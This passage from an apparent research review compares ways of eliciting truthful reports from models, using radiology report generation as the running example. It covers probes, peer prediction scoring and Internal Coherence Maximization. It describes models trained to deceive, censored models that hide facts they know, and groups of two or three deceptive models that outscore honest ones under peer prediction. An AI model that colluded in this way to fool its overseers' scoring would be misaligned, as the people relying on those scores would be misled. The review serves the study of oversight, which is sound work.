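The scans and labels come from CT-RATE. *CT-AGRG* (2024), which describes another system trained on this collection, explains that RadBERT extracted the 18 labels from the radiologists' reports. An abnormality that the radiologist didn't mention therefore usually counts as absent. The cleaned labels in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* come from the same reports.

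The 0.848 therefore measures how well the internal state predicts what the radiologist wrote. If a probe detected a real abnormality that the radiologist had missed, its score would fall. SelfCue mostly recovers findings that the radiologist wrote and the model left out, so it may be making the model better at simulating radiologists. In the running example, SelfCue could help a system that had found only four of the reference's six facts find the other two, but its training doesn't encourage adding the four facts that the reference lacks.

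Same-day CT scans would allow a stronger test, as they would for a checking model. Researchers could train a probe on an X-ray model's activations to predict effusions seen on CT, then check whether the probe detects effusions that neither the radiologist nor the model reported. To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, they could remove it from the activations and see whether the model's reports on other effusions change. But simple changes to the activations may not be enough. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work on medical language models in which a probe could read the relevant information but a fixed adjustment to the activations didn't correct the answers.

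A model's own answers can be more convincing evidence of what it holds than a probe's results. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to censor political topics sometimes correctly state facts that they usually deny or leave out.

### Scoring models against each other

Peer prediction rewards a model for answers that help predict what other models answer. Economists developed the idea for surveys and reviews, which have no answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models.

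Several models answer the same question. One serves as the source, whose answer is under evaluation, and another as the target. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after it reads the source's answer. The source's score is

$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{target's answer})$$

In an invented example, the target reports a pneumothorax, a report the expert had considered 10% likely. If the source also reports one and this raises the expert's estimate to 60%, the source gains log 6, or 1.79. If the source falsely denies it and the estimate falls to 5%, the source loses 0.69. The answering models take turns as source and target, and each model's total is the sum of its scores as a source. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, only how one model's answer changes the likelihood of another's.

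Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium under this score, meaning no model can expect to gain by deceiving while the others and the expert are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption when there are many models and experts drawn from the same population.

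To test the method in training, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and no answer key. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

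Peer prediction detected deception best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on the source. A strong expert can often predict the target's answer without help, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

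The results varied widely by model and subject. Qiu and colleagues paired six experts with six models, each of which answered once honestly and once deceptively. The honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A strong expert could also make the scores misleading. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, the correlation between scores and correct answers was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of the same size. Where a capable and trustworthy judge exists, it is probably a better choice than peer prediction.

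### Errors that the models share

Peer prediction deals well with a stock phrase that every system always writes. If the expert already expects "unchanged from prior" in every report, a source gains nothing by including it.

Shared mistakes about particular patients are harder. Suppose several systems mistake the same shadow for a nodule. The expert gives a 5% chance that the target will mention a nodule, then raises it to 60% after reading a source that mentions one. If the target does mention one, the source gains 2.48 for a false finding. A system that correctly calls the area normal might lower the estimate to 2%, and would lose 0.92. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because systems that share the mistake are honestly reporting what they believe, and the score rewards that whether or not the belief is true.

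A system can also lose points for reporting a true finding that the other systems leave out. Suppose a source reports a slight effusion, which raises the expert's estimate that the target will mention one from 10% to 40%. If the target has learned radiologists' habits and doesn't mention it, the source loses 0.41. An expert that accounted for those habits would raise its estimate less, so the loss would be smaller. But with several systems trained on the same kind of report, System B would still gain little from its four further facts.

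Deliberate deception by several models causes similar trouble. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four models were deceptive, and results were mixed with three.

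### Labels that fit together

Models can also generate their own training labels. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with unlabelled examples, such as questions with proposed answers, and looks for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. The main part of the score is

$$\sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

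where $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ is its label, such as "true" or "false". The score is high when the model could guess each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels follow one idea. A second part penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without it, the method could do well by marking everything correct, since such labels are easy to predict.

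Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method labels one example at a time and keeps or rejects each label based on how it changes the score. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

Training with Wen and colleagues' method worked about as well as training on the tests' own labels, and better than training on labels from crowd workers, on tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. They also used it to help train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another Claude model rated this assistant above one trained with human labels, though a model's rating is weaker evidence of truthfulness than agreement with an answer key.

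The result on common misconceptions is encouraging, because the method could have found labels for what people commonly believe instead of what is true. But training text often corrects popular misconceptions, while radiology reports rarely correct omissions in earlier reports. Training therefore gives a model less basis for separating "true of this patient" from "what a radiologist would write". Both ideas are coherent, so a rule against contradictions doesn't select between them.

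Wen and colleagues note that their method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. It can't discover that a user happens to prefer poems about the sun, for example. If radiologists' habits are more prominent in a model than the patient's condition, the labels could follow those habits. Researchers could test for this by checking the labels on statements where the habits and the condition lead to different answers, such as a statement about a slight effusion that CT shows but the radiologist's report omits. The method also has trouble with long inputs, because the model has to see many labelled examples at once, so researchers would probably have to apply it to single statements instead of whole reports.
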